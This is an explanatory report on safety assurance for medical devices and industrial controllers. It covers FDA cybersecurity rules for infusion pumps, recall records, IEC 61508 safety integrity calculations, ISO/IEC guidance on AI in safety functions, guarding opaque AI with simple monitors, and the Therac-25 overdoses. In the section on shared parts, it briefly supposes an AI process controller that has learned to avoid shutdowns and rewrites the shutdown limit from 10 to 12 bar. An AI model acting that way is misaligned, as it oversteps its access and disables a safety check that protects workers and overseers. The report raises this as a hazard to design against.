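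The FDA reads the second condition broadly. It considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, a network socket, a serial port or a USB port, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online. A pump that a technician plugs into a laptop once a year would count. Because the definition is so broad, how much work the law requires matters more than which devices it covers.

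Manufacturers of cyber devices have three main duties. First, they must give the FDA a plan for monitoring, identifying and addressing weaknesses that emerge after sale. The plan must include a procedure for coordinated disclosure, so that researchers can report flaws and users learn of them in an orderly way. Second, manufacturers must have processes that provide reasonable assurance of security. Third, they must make updates available, on a regular, justified schedule for known unacceptable weaknesses and as soon as possible, outside that schedule, for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks.

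The last duty is to provide a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the device's software, including commercial and open-source ones. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, the manufacturer can use the list to quickly find which of its pumps contain that component. Without the list, engineers may have to search through old products by hand.

The duty to provide updates addresses the main problem in the MiniMed case, which was that Medtronic could not repair the pumps. But the law applies when a company submits a device to the FDA, so it does not automatically cover older pumps already in use. It also only requires manufacturers to make updates available, so hospitals still have to install them.

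The ability to connect is a better threshold for cybersecurity rules than actuation would be. Outsiders can attack a device that moves nothing, and a compromised monitor may give them a route to a pump. Manufacturers of fairly harmless devices also have to produce cybersecurity plans and component lists under this threshold, so Congress let the government exempt types of device.

### The guidance of February 2026

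The law does not specify how a manufacturer should show that a pump is secure. The FDA gives the details in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February. It replaced a June 2025 version, partly to match a new quality regulation that took effect on 2 February. The guidance covers more devices than section 524B does, including devices with software but no connection.

The FDA recommends starting with a threat model. For a hospital pump, engineers would list everything the pump exchanges data with, such as the server that stores drug limits, the server that supplies updates and the hospital's patient records. They would then ask what an attacker could do at each connection and choose a defense. The FDA suggests assuming that an attacker already controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages. An attacker who records a genuine, encrypted command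 to give a dose may be able to replay it without decoding it, unless the pump checks that each command is new.

The security architecture comes next, a set of diagrams and explanations showing how data and commands travel and what protects them. The FDA asks for at least four views, covering the following: the whole system, the path that updates take, attacks that could harm many patients at once, and particular uses (such as programming the device or delivering treatment) in which a security failure could affect safety.

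Manufacturers should then test the defenses. In fuzz testing, engineers feed the device malformed or unexpected data to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, they try to break in. The FDA wants to know who did the penetration testing and how independent they were of the designers, since people who test a system they built tend to overlook the flaws they missed while building it.

Some of the FDA's recommended controls matter most for devices that can move something. Where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, the FDA recommends also requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch on the device. A remote attacker cannot press the switch, so this human in the loop protects against intruders as well as mistakes. The FDA also recommends that pumps check that incoming values fall within safe limits, and that designers specify how well the pumps can keep working if the network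 fails.

| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found after sale | A plan for monitoring, identifying and addressing them, with a disclosure procedure | Named staff, periodic security tests and a timeline for releasing patches |
| Updates | Regular updates, and faster ones for critical weaknesses | Cryptographic signatures on updates, and records of how long patches take to reach devices |
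| Software bill of materials | A list that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | A machine-readable list, with the date when support for each component ends |
| Design | Processes that provide reasonable assurance of security | A threat model, the four architecture views and a security risk assessment |
| Testing | No specific test | Fuzz testing, scans for known weaknesses and penetration testing |

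The right-hand column is not binding, and manufacturers may meet the law in other ways. But they have reason to follow it, because the FDA can refuse to clear a device whose security evidence is inadequate. In the agency's example, alarm software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer's further evidence were inadequate, the FDA would probably find that the software was not substantially equivalent to the product already on the market.

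A rule limited to actuators would not cover alarm software or bedside monitors, because neither moves anything. In the FDA's example of harm to many patients, every bedside monitor on a network restarts at once and there are too few staff to watch everyone.

### Why the FDA judges exploitability and not probability

Safety engineers usually judge a hazard by the severity and likelihood of harm. The FDA thinks likelihood doesn't work for cybersecurity because some security failures are deliberate, and manufacturers can't predict from past data or modeling how often people will attack a particular pump. It therefore thinks manufacturers should judge the severity of harm together with exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness. The Department of Defense grades software by its degree of control for a similar reason.

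Suppose a pump freezes whenever it receives a certain garbled message, and ordinary network errors produce that message once in every 100,000 infusions. A hospital that runs 300 infusions a day would see the fault about once a year. If nurses can restart the pump quickly, an engineer might reasonably accept that risk. But an attacker who discovers the message could send it to every pump in the building, and again after each restart.

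For this reason the FDA recommends separate safety and security assessments, with a method for passing security risks into the safety assessment. It also warns that devices tend to become easier to exploit as they age. If a penetration tester can break into a pump today, more people will probably be able to do so in five years, when the pump may still be in use.

This approach gives manufacturers little help with setting priorities. A flaw that is easy to exploit but interests no one can get the same rating as one that criminals are actively looking for. The FDA partly deals with this by telling manufacturers to design out any flaw listed in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Still, a manufacturer with a limited budget cannot directly compare a security flaw with, say, an alarm that fails once in 10,000 uses.

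### The thermometer in a control loop

The FDA expects security work to increase with risk, and gives a thermometer as an example. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security controls and a description of little more than its hardware and software. If the same thermometer is part of a safety-critical control loop, or connects to a network or other devices, the FDA expects more substantial design and development work.

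Suppose the loop includes a machine that warms or cools a patient during surgery. If an attacker makes the thermometer report 34°C, the machine will heat a patient whose temperature is normal. The thermometer itself still moves nothing, but it now needs more assurance because the machine acts on its readings without a nurse seeing them first.

But connecting the thermometer to a network also raises the grade, even if its readings only go to a screen, so actuation is not the threshold here. A thermometer in a control loop also needs some way to send its readings, often a port or radio that the FDA would count as the ability to connect. If the thermometer contains software, it will probably be a cyber device already.

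The FDA makes a similar comparison in discussing how often manufacturers should release updates. A connected thermometer that only reports temperatures may pose less risk than a connected surgical robot, so its regular update cycle can be longer. But the agency adds that an attacker may use the thermometer to reach other devices. A manufacturer therefore cannot grade a product's risk only by what the product itself does.

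The company that makes the thermometer may not know where a hospital will use it, so the FDA asks manufacturers to plan for the worst environment they can reasonably expect. That is sensible for security, but it could lead makers of simple sensors to either do a lot of extra work or add a label forbidding use in control loops.

### AI and changes to the algorithm

The FDA mentions AI once in the guidance, to clarify that its general security objectives also apply to devices containing AI. It sets no separate security requirements for machine learning.

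The FDA's treatment of algorithm changes may matter more for AI. The agency lists them among changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, as long as the software's structure and connections stay the same. A manufacturer making such a change can submit less security documentation, but it still has to provide the bill of materials and tell the FDA about any critical vulnerabilities.

A company that replaced a dosing formula with a trained model might qualify if the model needed no new connections or changes to the software's structure. That makes sense for ordinary break-ins, since the change would not affect who could reach the pump. But the model could be vulnerable to attacks that the formula was not, such as tampering with its training data, and the guidance does not discuss these. The FDA's safety review, not its cybersecurity review, covers whether the model calculates safe doses.

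### Harm from ordinary faults

Ordinary faults account for far more reported harm than attacks. From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Seventy were class II, meaning that the harm would be temporary, reversible or unlikely to be serious. Fourteen were class I, meaning that there was a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The reports included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* gives 710. A report does not prove that the pump caused the death, and many patients on pumps are already very ill.

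In a 2010 white paper, the FDA concluded that many infusion pump problems seemed to come from poor design and engineering, and that handling them case by case had been inadequate. In early 2026 the agency's *Infusion Pumps* web page still gave the 2005–2009 totals, so the best recent figures come from other sources.

Chen analyzed the FDA's public databases in June 2026 and found 1,180 infusion pump recalls over more than two decades. Only 584 had a class in the data, and 189 of those were class I. There were 27 class I recalls in 2025, nearly twice the FDA's total of class I recalls for 2005 to 2009. The two counts may rest on different definitions of a recall, so the comparison does not prove that pumps have become more dangerous, but class I recalls have continued.

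Chen overstates the evidence in describing software and alarm defects as the dominant causes. "Software" appears in 145 of the 1,180 stated reasons and "alarm" in 124. These are the two most common terms in the count, ahead of leaks (72) and blockages (61), but at least three quarters of the reasons mention neither. A smaller academic analysis that Chen cites attributed 17 of 70 adverse events to software and 15 to alarms.

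Unlike the Symbiq and MiniMed cases, some recalls involved reported injuries and deaths. Chen links a 2020 recall of about 774,000 Alaris pumps to 55 injuries and one death. According to MedTech Dive, Infutronix withdrew its Nimbus pumps after nearly 3,700 complaints, which included six serious injuries and one death.

Attacks still deserve attention despite these numbers. A faulty pump usually harms only the patient attached to it, while one intrusion could affect a whole ward. Attackers can also change their behavior quickly, so a low rate of attacks in one decade is a less reliable guide to the next than a low rate of battery failures would be. But the record does show that a pump can be very dangerous without an attacker.

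### Would a cybersecurity review have caught these faults?

The worst fault with a clearly described cause was in Baxter's Spectrum pumps. If staff restarted an infusion without fully clearing a blockage between the bag and the pump, the pump might not sound the alarm again. It could appear to work normally while the patient received too little of the drug or none. According to OR Manager, Baxter had received reports of 51 serious injuries and three deaths over five years that were possibly linked to the problem.

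A cybersecurity review would probably have missed this failure, because every command came from an authorized person and no data had been altered. Finding it would have required ordinary safety testing of what happens when a nurse only partly clears a blockage.

Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump is a more mixed case. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) describes two faults. After a long time unplugged, the pump could show the wrong battery level and then shut down without the usual warning. It could also freeze if someone typed an infusion rate that began with two zeros and exceeded the drug's limit. Fuzz testing tries this kind of odd input, so it might well have found the second fault, but it would be less likely to find the first.

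Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Class I recall* reports two serious injuries and no deaths linked to the Ivenix faults by November 2025. Even if the frozen screen caused both injuries, security testing could have prevented at most two of the 53 serious injuries reported for the Baxter and Ivenix faults, and none of the deaths. That is a small share, though it comes from only two recalls.

Hospitals were to repair the Ivenix pumps by installing version 5.10.2, but that version had a battery fault of its own. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump could report a false battery health value, typically 69%, and then shut down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in. On 30 April 2026 Fresenius Kabi told hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in until another update was ready. At the time, it had no reports of serious injuries from this fault.

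Updates can introduce faults as well as remove them. The day before Fresenius Kabi's letter, ICU Medical began a recall of its Plum Solo pump, which could fail to warn a nurse that a dose exceeded a recommended limit. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) lists the cause as a change in software design. Section 524B pushes manufacturers to release security updates promptly, so they need to test quickly and thoroughly for side effects. The FDA recommends keeping the original test suites and development tools for this purpose.

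Security controls might also have helped with software that should not have been installed. In June 2025 Baxter began a recall because two versions of its Spectrum pump had ended up with each other's software, which made flow rates inaccurate. Chen also describes a recall of Zyno Medical pumps after the company released unvalidated software. A pump that checks a digital signature and confirms that software is meant for its model could have rejected Baxter's mismatched versions. A signature shows where software came from, not whether it works, so the same check would not have stopped Zyno's release if the company had signed it.

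Other faults are unrelated to software. *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026) describes tubing sets that make some Alaris pumps less accurate than the manufacturer, BD, had disclosed, mostly at very low flow rates or with small doses. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths from this by August 2026, but the FDA warned that staff might not realize that the pump had caused a change in a patient's condition.

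The Baxter blockage fault and the original Ivenix faults could hurt someone without a network connection. A pump with the same defects but no means of connecting would fall outside section 524B and be just as dangerous to the patient.

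## Industrial safety controllers and functional safety standards

Like infusion pumps, boilers and chemical reactors can be dangerous without an attacker or a network connection. The process industries dealt with this problem long before anyone proposed AI controllers. They require strict assurance for equipment that a plant relies on to prevent a particular accident, regardless of whether the equipment moves anything or can connect to a network. The strictest rules therefore apply to a shutdown system that sits idle for years, but may not apply to a controller that moves valves all day.

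The main functional safety standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Standards for cars and machinery build on it. Its second edition, *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), replaced one from 1998. According to Ladkin (2008), a specialist in system safety, Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has made a system's risk as low as reasonably practicable, which English law requires.

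### A pressure vessel with two systems

Suppose a plant heats chemicals in a vessel. A process controller reads the pressure several times a second and adjusts the heater and an outlet valve to keep it at 8 bar. A separate shutdown system has its own pressure sensor. If the pressure reaches 10 bar, the shutdown system cuts the heater and opens a vent. Both systems command actuators, and the process controller does so far more often.

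Under IEC 61508, work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the accidents that could happen, such as a heated pressure vessel bursting, work out how each could start, and estimate how often it would happen and how much harm it would do. The analysis also shows whether the plant needs functional safety at all. *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, an introductory guide, gives the example of specialised insulation, which protects against heat but does not count as functional safety because no system has to act. A vessel wall thick enough to survive any pressure the heater could produce would not count either, for the same reason. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a 2024 ISO/IEC technical report (TR 5469), explains that IEC 61508 ranks safer design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third.

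If a thicker wall is impractical, the engineers define a safety function that cuts the heat and opens the vent at 10 bar. IEC (2005) gives a much simpler example, an interlock that prevents a machine's rotating blade from running while its cover is open.

The engineers then give the safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first two numerical columns apply to functions that act at most once a year, and the last applies to functions that act more often or run continuously.

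| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

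These figures work best for random hardware failures, such as a relay that wears out. Engineers can estimate how often relays fail and add a second one. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, manufacturing or procedures, and only a change there removes it. If a programmer types 12 bar instead of 10, every copy of the shutdown system has the same error, so adding a second copy doesn't help.

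IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) points out that the numerical targets therefore apply to the whole safety function, and that the standard sets no explicit failure rate for the software inside it. For software, a higher SIL mainly means more demanding methods of design, review and testing.

Someone independent must also assess the result, and the IEC standard sets the minimum level of independence. A single independent person can assess a SIL 1 function, but SIL 3 requires at least an independent department, and SIL 4 requires an independent organization.

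### How a controller changes the shutdown system's target

The SIL the vessel needs depends on two numbers. One is how often people are willing to let it burst. Suppose the tolerable rate is 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. Engineering cannot supply this number, because how much risk to tolerate is a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits (Bloomfield and Rushby, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, 2024).

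The other number is how often the shutdown system has to act. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. If the process controller lets the pressure reach 10 bar once every ten years, there are 0.1 demands a year. The vessel bursts only if a demand occurs and the shutdown system fails, so the allowable probability of failure is the tolerable rate divided by the demand rate:

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

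That is 1 in 2,000, which falls in SIL 3.

Now suppose the company replaces the process controller with an AI system that raises output by running the vessel closer to its limit. The pressure reaches 10 bar once a year:

0.00005 ÷ 1 = 0.00005

The shutdown system must now fail no more than once in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. The existing system is no longer good enough, even though it has not changed and the AI is not part of it. If the AI caused more than one demand a year, the per-hour column would apply, and the same tolerable rate would be about six dangerous failures per billion hours, which is also SIL 4.

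Moving from SIL 3 to SIL 4 is expensive. The *IEC 61508 FAQ* from Green Hills Software, which sells software for programmable electronic systems, describes SIL 3 as the highest level that a single such system can achieve. To reach SIL 4, a company would probably need a second system of a different kind and an outside organization to assess the result.

It could instead add a simple relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure forces it open. If the valve fails once in 100 demands, and for reasons unrelated to the shutdown system, the allowance for the shutdown system rises by a factor of 100 to 0.005, so the electronics need to meet only SIL 2. Nothing in the valve's design is specific to AI. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace health and safety, presents such measures as successive layers of protection.

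### What a company may claim for an ordinary controller

IEC 61508 limits a company's ability to avoid these requirements by assuming that its controller almost never fails. Omron (2025), a maker of industrial control equipment, summarizes the conditions for leaving a controller outside the safety rules. Engineers must assume that the controller fails dangerously more than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). They must also provide evidence that it achieves the rate they assume, identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures, and keep it separate from the safety system.

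The assumed rate of one demand every ten years is therefore close to the best a company can claim for an ordinary controller. To claim a lower rate, the company has to develop the controller itself as a safety-related system.

As a result, an AI controller that causes more demands raises the target for the shutdown system, but one that causes fewer demands barely lowers it. To lower the target for the vessel's shutdown system to SIL 2, the company would have to claim less than one demand in 20 years, which the standard doesn't allow for an ordinary controller. The asymmetry seems reasonable, because the company has a financial interest in optimistic numbers and the shutdown system is much easier to check than the controller.

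Gathering evidence for the assumed failure rate may be a bigger obstacle. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that a controller fails dangerously no more than once in ten years. Ten identical plants could accumulate that in three years. A company with one plant and a new AI controller would need three years to support a claim of even one failure a year. The shutdown system might therefore need to meet SIL 4 because nobody can yet show that the AI rarely fails dangerously, even if that is true.

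### Parts that both systems share

The calculation assumes that whatever makes a shutdown necessary does not also disable the shutdown system. IEC's guidance on setting safety integrity levels (SILs) gives an example where this assumption fails, a common-cause failure that affects both the controller and the safety system.

Suppose a plant saves money by connecting the controller and the shutdown system to the same pressure sensor. If the sensor sticks at 8 bar, the controller keeps heating and the shutdown system does not detect the rising pressure. If the shutdown system is needed once every ten years, and the shared sensor is the cause one time in 50, the vessel would burst from this cause alone at a rate of 0.002 a year. That is 40 times the tolerable rate, however good the rest of the shutdown system is.

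Besides sensors, the two systems might share a power supply, a network, or a technician who sets both to the wrong limit. Designers sometimes give up the separation altogether, as with the Therac-25 radiation machine, which relied on software for protection that an earlier model provided in hardware. An AI controller that can write to the shutdown system's settings might also raise the limit from 10 bar to 12 if it has learned to avoid shutdowns because they reduce output.

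### Counting failure-free trials

The company can use testing to show that the shutdown system meets its target failure probability of 0.0005. If the true probability is 0.0005, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.9995 to the power of *n*, which falls to 5% at about 6,000 trials. A worse system would have an even smaller chance, so after 6,000 trials without a failure the company can claim the target with 95% confidence. Ladkin's rule of thumb is that the number of failure-free trials needed is 3 divided by the target probability for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by it for 99%.

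Real demands come once in ten years, so the trials must run on a simulator. At ten minutes each, 6,000 trials would take about six weeks of continuous running. Testing against the SIL 4 target of 0.00005 would take 60,000 trials, or nearly 14 months.

The nuclear industry has a precedent for this kind of test. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a power company's offer to test its reactor's shutdown software. The target was a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Showing this takes 4,603 demands without a failure, and the company planned to run 5,000. The target was fairly modest because the reactor also had a simple secondary shutdown system without software. Even so, the test supplemented a licensing process that rested on other arguments.

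If the software fails during the test, engineers must fix the fault and then decide how long the next test should be. Even bad software will eventually pass if its makers can keep repeating the same test. Littlewood and Wright calculate that a failure on the first demand should lengthen the next test to 6,634 demands. A failure on the 1,000th demand calls for 5,635 more, and a failure on the last one for only 2,033, because the long run without failures before it is still evidence of reliability. These figures assume that the repair introduces no new fault.

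The arithmetic also assumes that the trials represent real use, which Ladkin shows can easily be wrong. In one case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Ladkin also describes programs that enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. Such a program could run for years without receiving that combination, then be installed at a plant where it occurs occasionally, and fail each time.

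An AI process controller can invalidate a test in the same way. Suppose the 6,000 trials simulated the slow pressure rises that the old controller tended to cause. If the AI opens and closes valves much faster, the pressure may climb in ways that no trial included. The old test results would then be weak evidence of how the shutdown system will perform, even though its hardware and software are unchanged. The company would need new trials that simulate the AI's failures, and perhaps more after each retraining.

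### Where testing runs out

Some reliability targets are too strict to verify by testing, however well a company designs its tests. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

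In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that an observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it just an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Anyone who wants much more confidence than that needs grounds other than the program's failure-free record.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence of software reliability in the record of the development method and in the use of several independent programs, and found both disappointing. If a method has succeeded in eight projects out of eight, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the ninth at 90%, far short of what a SIL 4 function needs. This matters for IEC 61508, which deals with software largely by prescribing methods.

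The benefit of running several versions of a program depends on whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that vote on each output, each with a 1 in a million chance of failing on each run. At one run per second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so nobody can assume independence, and proving it takes as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system.

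According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Statisticians have since found more efficient ways to use test evidence. For example, *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020) shows how to combine failure-free tests of separate components into a claim about a whole system, which helps when the complete system isn't available for long tests.

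Testing works well for lower targets. Demonstrating the upper limit of SIL 1 at 95% confidence takes about 30 failure-free trials, and that of SIL 2 takes about 300. The mathematics also suits shutdown systems better than most software. Ladkin notes that protection functions often return to the same initial state after each use, so one trial does not affect the next. A process controller, by contrast, runs continuously, and its next action may depend on hours of earlier readings. A company can therefore produce proof most readily for the shutdown system, which is a good practical reason to put the heaviest burden of proof there.

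### Where AI fits in the standards

IEC 61508 has long included AI, but only briefly. Its part on software, IEC 61508-3, lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among the techniques for designing a program's architecture. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1, and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers can still use a technique marked this way if they justify it to the assessor. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system, so it does not clearly settle whether a trained neural network could decide when to shut down a plant.

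ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses that question more directly. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it. The report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It also includes an example classification with six usage levels, which the table applies to the pressure vessel.

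| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make the function's decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to shut down |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, where it cannot make those decisions | A model checks the shutdown sensor for signs of wear |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make automatic decisions | A coding model drafts the shutdown program |
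| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | A coding model drafts the sensor check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI process controller changes how often the pressure reaches 10 bar |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model writes production reports from copied data |

The levels do not correspond to physical actuation. The process controller at C moves valves all day. The coding model at B1 never commands anything and may not be running when the plant is, but its mistake could leave the vessel unprotected.

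Advisory software can also be at level C. If a program recommends a higher operating pressure and the operators adopt it, demands on the shutdown system increase, just as they would if the program had changed the setting itself. A threshold based on actuation would not cover this program, but a hazard analysis of what affects the demand rate should identify it.

Actuation has some influence within the scheme. A1 and A2 differ in whether the AI can make decisions automatically, which resembles the difference between acting and advising. But ISO and IEC add that a diagnostic tool's rating can change with its role. If a plant's safety depends on a model detecting that the shutdown sensor has failed, the model matters a great deal even though it only reports.

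A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI that does not fully fit those standards, but for which developers can identify other suitable methods. Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might belong in Class I, while a large neural network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

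A trained model's behavior comes more from data than from a written specification. The model may mishandle an important case that is missing from the data, and dangerous pressure rises are rare in the records of a well-run plant. A model that keeps learning in use also gradually diverges from the version that passed the tests. If a shutdown function updated itself every night, engineers could not rely on 6,000 trials run a month earlier.

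TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers without setting requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, was still in draft in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was a committee draft, and comments closed on 11 April. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2, the series comes from a joint group of AI and functional safety experts and covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. The IEC has also been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508.

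### Guarding the AI or trusting it

Standards committees still have to decide how much to trust AI components. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International argue for very little trust. They contrast the "trustworthy" approach, which tries to provide assurance for the AI itself, with their own "dependability" approach, which treats the AI as too poorly understood to trust and surrounds it with simpler systems that can be trusted.

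Bloomfield and Rushby start from the premise that engineers trust ordinary critical software because they have tested it and because they know how it works and can explain why it will behave safely. With machine learning, engineers usually lack that knowledge, so they rely on random tests, attempts to provoke failures, and checks of robustness. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence. The older statistical papers support this view by showing that a clean test record is little evidence about rare failures.

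A guard only has to check that the plant stays within a region known to be safe, so it doesn't require a model of the AI and may need only a few measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear reactor, where protection systems monitor flows, temperatures and pressures without modeling the core in detail. The vessel is even simpler, because the shutdown system needs one pressure reading and one comparison, however complicated the AI controller may be.

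*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that regulators should focus more on the deployed system and its use than on the AI model. It recommends that they require or encourage features such as external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms, especially where the risk is high. It describes aligning opaque models as intractable and urges developers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

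A guard protects only against the hazards its designers identified. If nobody realizes that a mixture of chemicals can explode at normal pressure, a shutdown system that monitors only pressure won't stop an AI from preparing it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and regard hazard analysis and checking safety requirements as among the hardest and most failure-prone steps. They report that no accident involving a modern aircraft was caused by software failing to meet its specification. Investigators traced the accidents to safety requirements that did not cover the hazard. That record comes from conventional software, which makers reviewed slowly and at great expense, so it doesn't show that trained models would do as well. It does suggest that a high SIL provides little protection if engineers choose the wrong safety function.

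Supporters of the trustworthy approach have a stronger reply when the guard has to recognize something complicated. A guard can check pressure against a fixed number, but a guard for a self-driving car has to distinguish a child from a shadow, which probably takes AI. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such a guard may itself use machine learning, preferably of a different kind from the main system, and that the safety gained by using different systems is very hard to measure. Butler and Finelli's three voting programs show why. If the guard and the main system learned from similar pictures, both may fail to detect the same child.

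Another group of researchers, led by David Dalrymple, hopes to get much stronger evidence about AI behavior. Their "guaranteed safe" AI would combine a formal statement of what counts as safe, a model of the world, and a verifier that checks the AI's behavior against both. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the ambition but think the approach covers only three of the eight steps in critical engineering and leaves out hazard analysis.

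Guards also need a safe state to fall back on. The vessel has one, since it harms nobody once it is cold and vented, but an insulin pump or an aircraft in flight cannot simply be switched off. Even where stopping is safe, a guard with limited sensing has to err on the side of stopping. A light beam can stop a factory robot whenever anything crosses it, whether a worker or a cardboard box. The factory accepts some unnecessary stops in return for a safety function that it can test thousands of times.

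## Two failures of safety assessment: Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Designers do not always provide the kind of simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) left several out of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes. Neither machine used machine learning. Both makers and their regulators knew that the machines' physical actions could kill people, but engineers made mistakes in assessing the software and the people they expected to correct it.

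### A radiation machine without its old interlocks

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the overdoses from lawsuits, government files and correspondence. The reconstruction is all the more important because, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumors directly with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tumors, the beam struck a target to make X-rays, which then passed through a filter. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main hazard was an electron beam at the current used for X-ray treatment, with no target or filter between it and the patient.

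The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. A single programmer had developed the software over several years, reusing some code from older models.

In March 1986, a Therac-25 operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register edits. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and no check compared the two.

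The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose of only 6 units out of 202, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Simulations later put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment. He died five months later from complications of the overdose. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

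A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a certain counter was at zero. It added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as this happened, while the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and died that April from complications related to the overdose.

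Nobody has established which faults caused the other three overdoses. But the Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence about the missing hardware, because its software had the same data-entry fault as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students who edited treatment settings in odd ways kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses. The fault was only a nuisance because the protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on.

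### Numbers that left out the software

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works backward through the failures that could cause it. The analysts left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. They attributed the remaining computer errors to faulty hardware and random disturbances, such as alpha particles. They gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 1 in 100 billion and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 in a billion, without justifying either figure.

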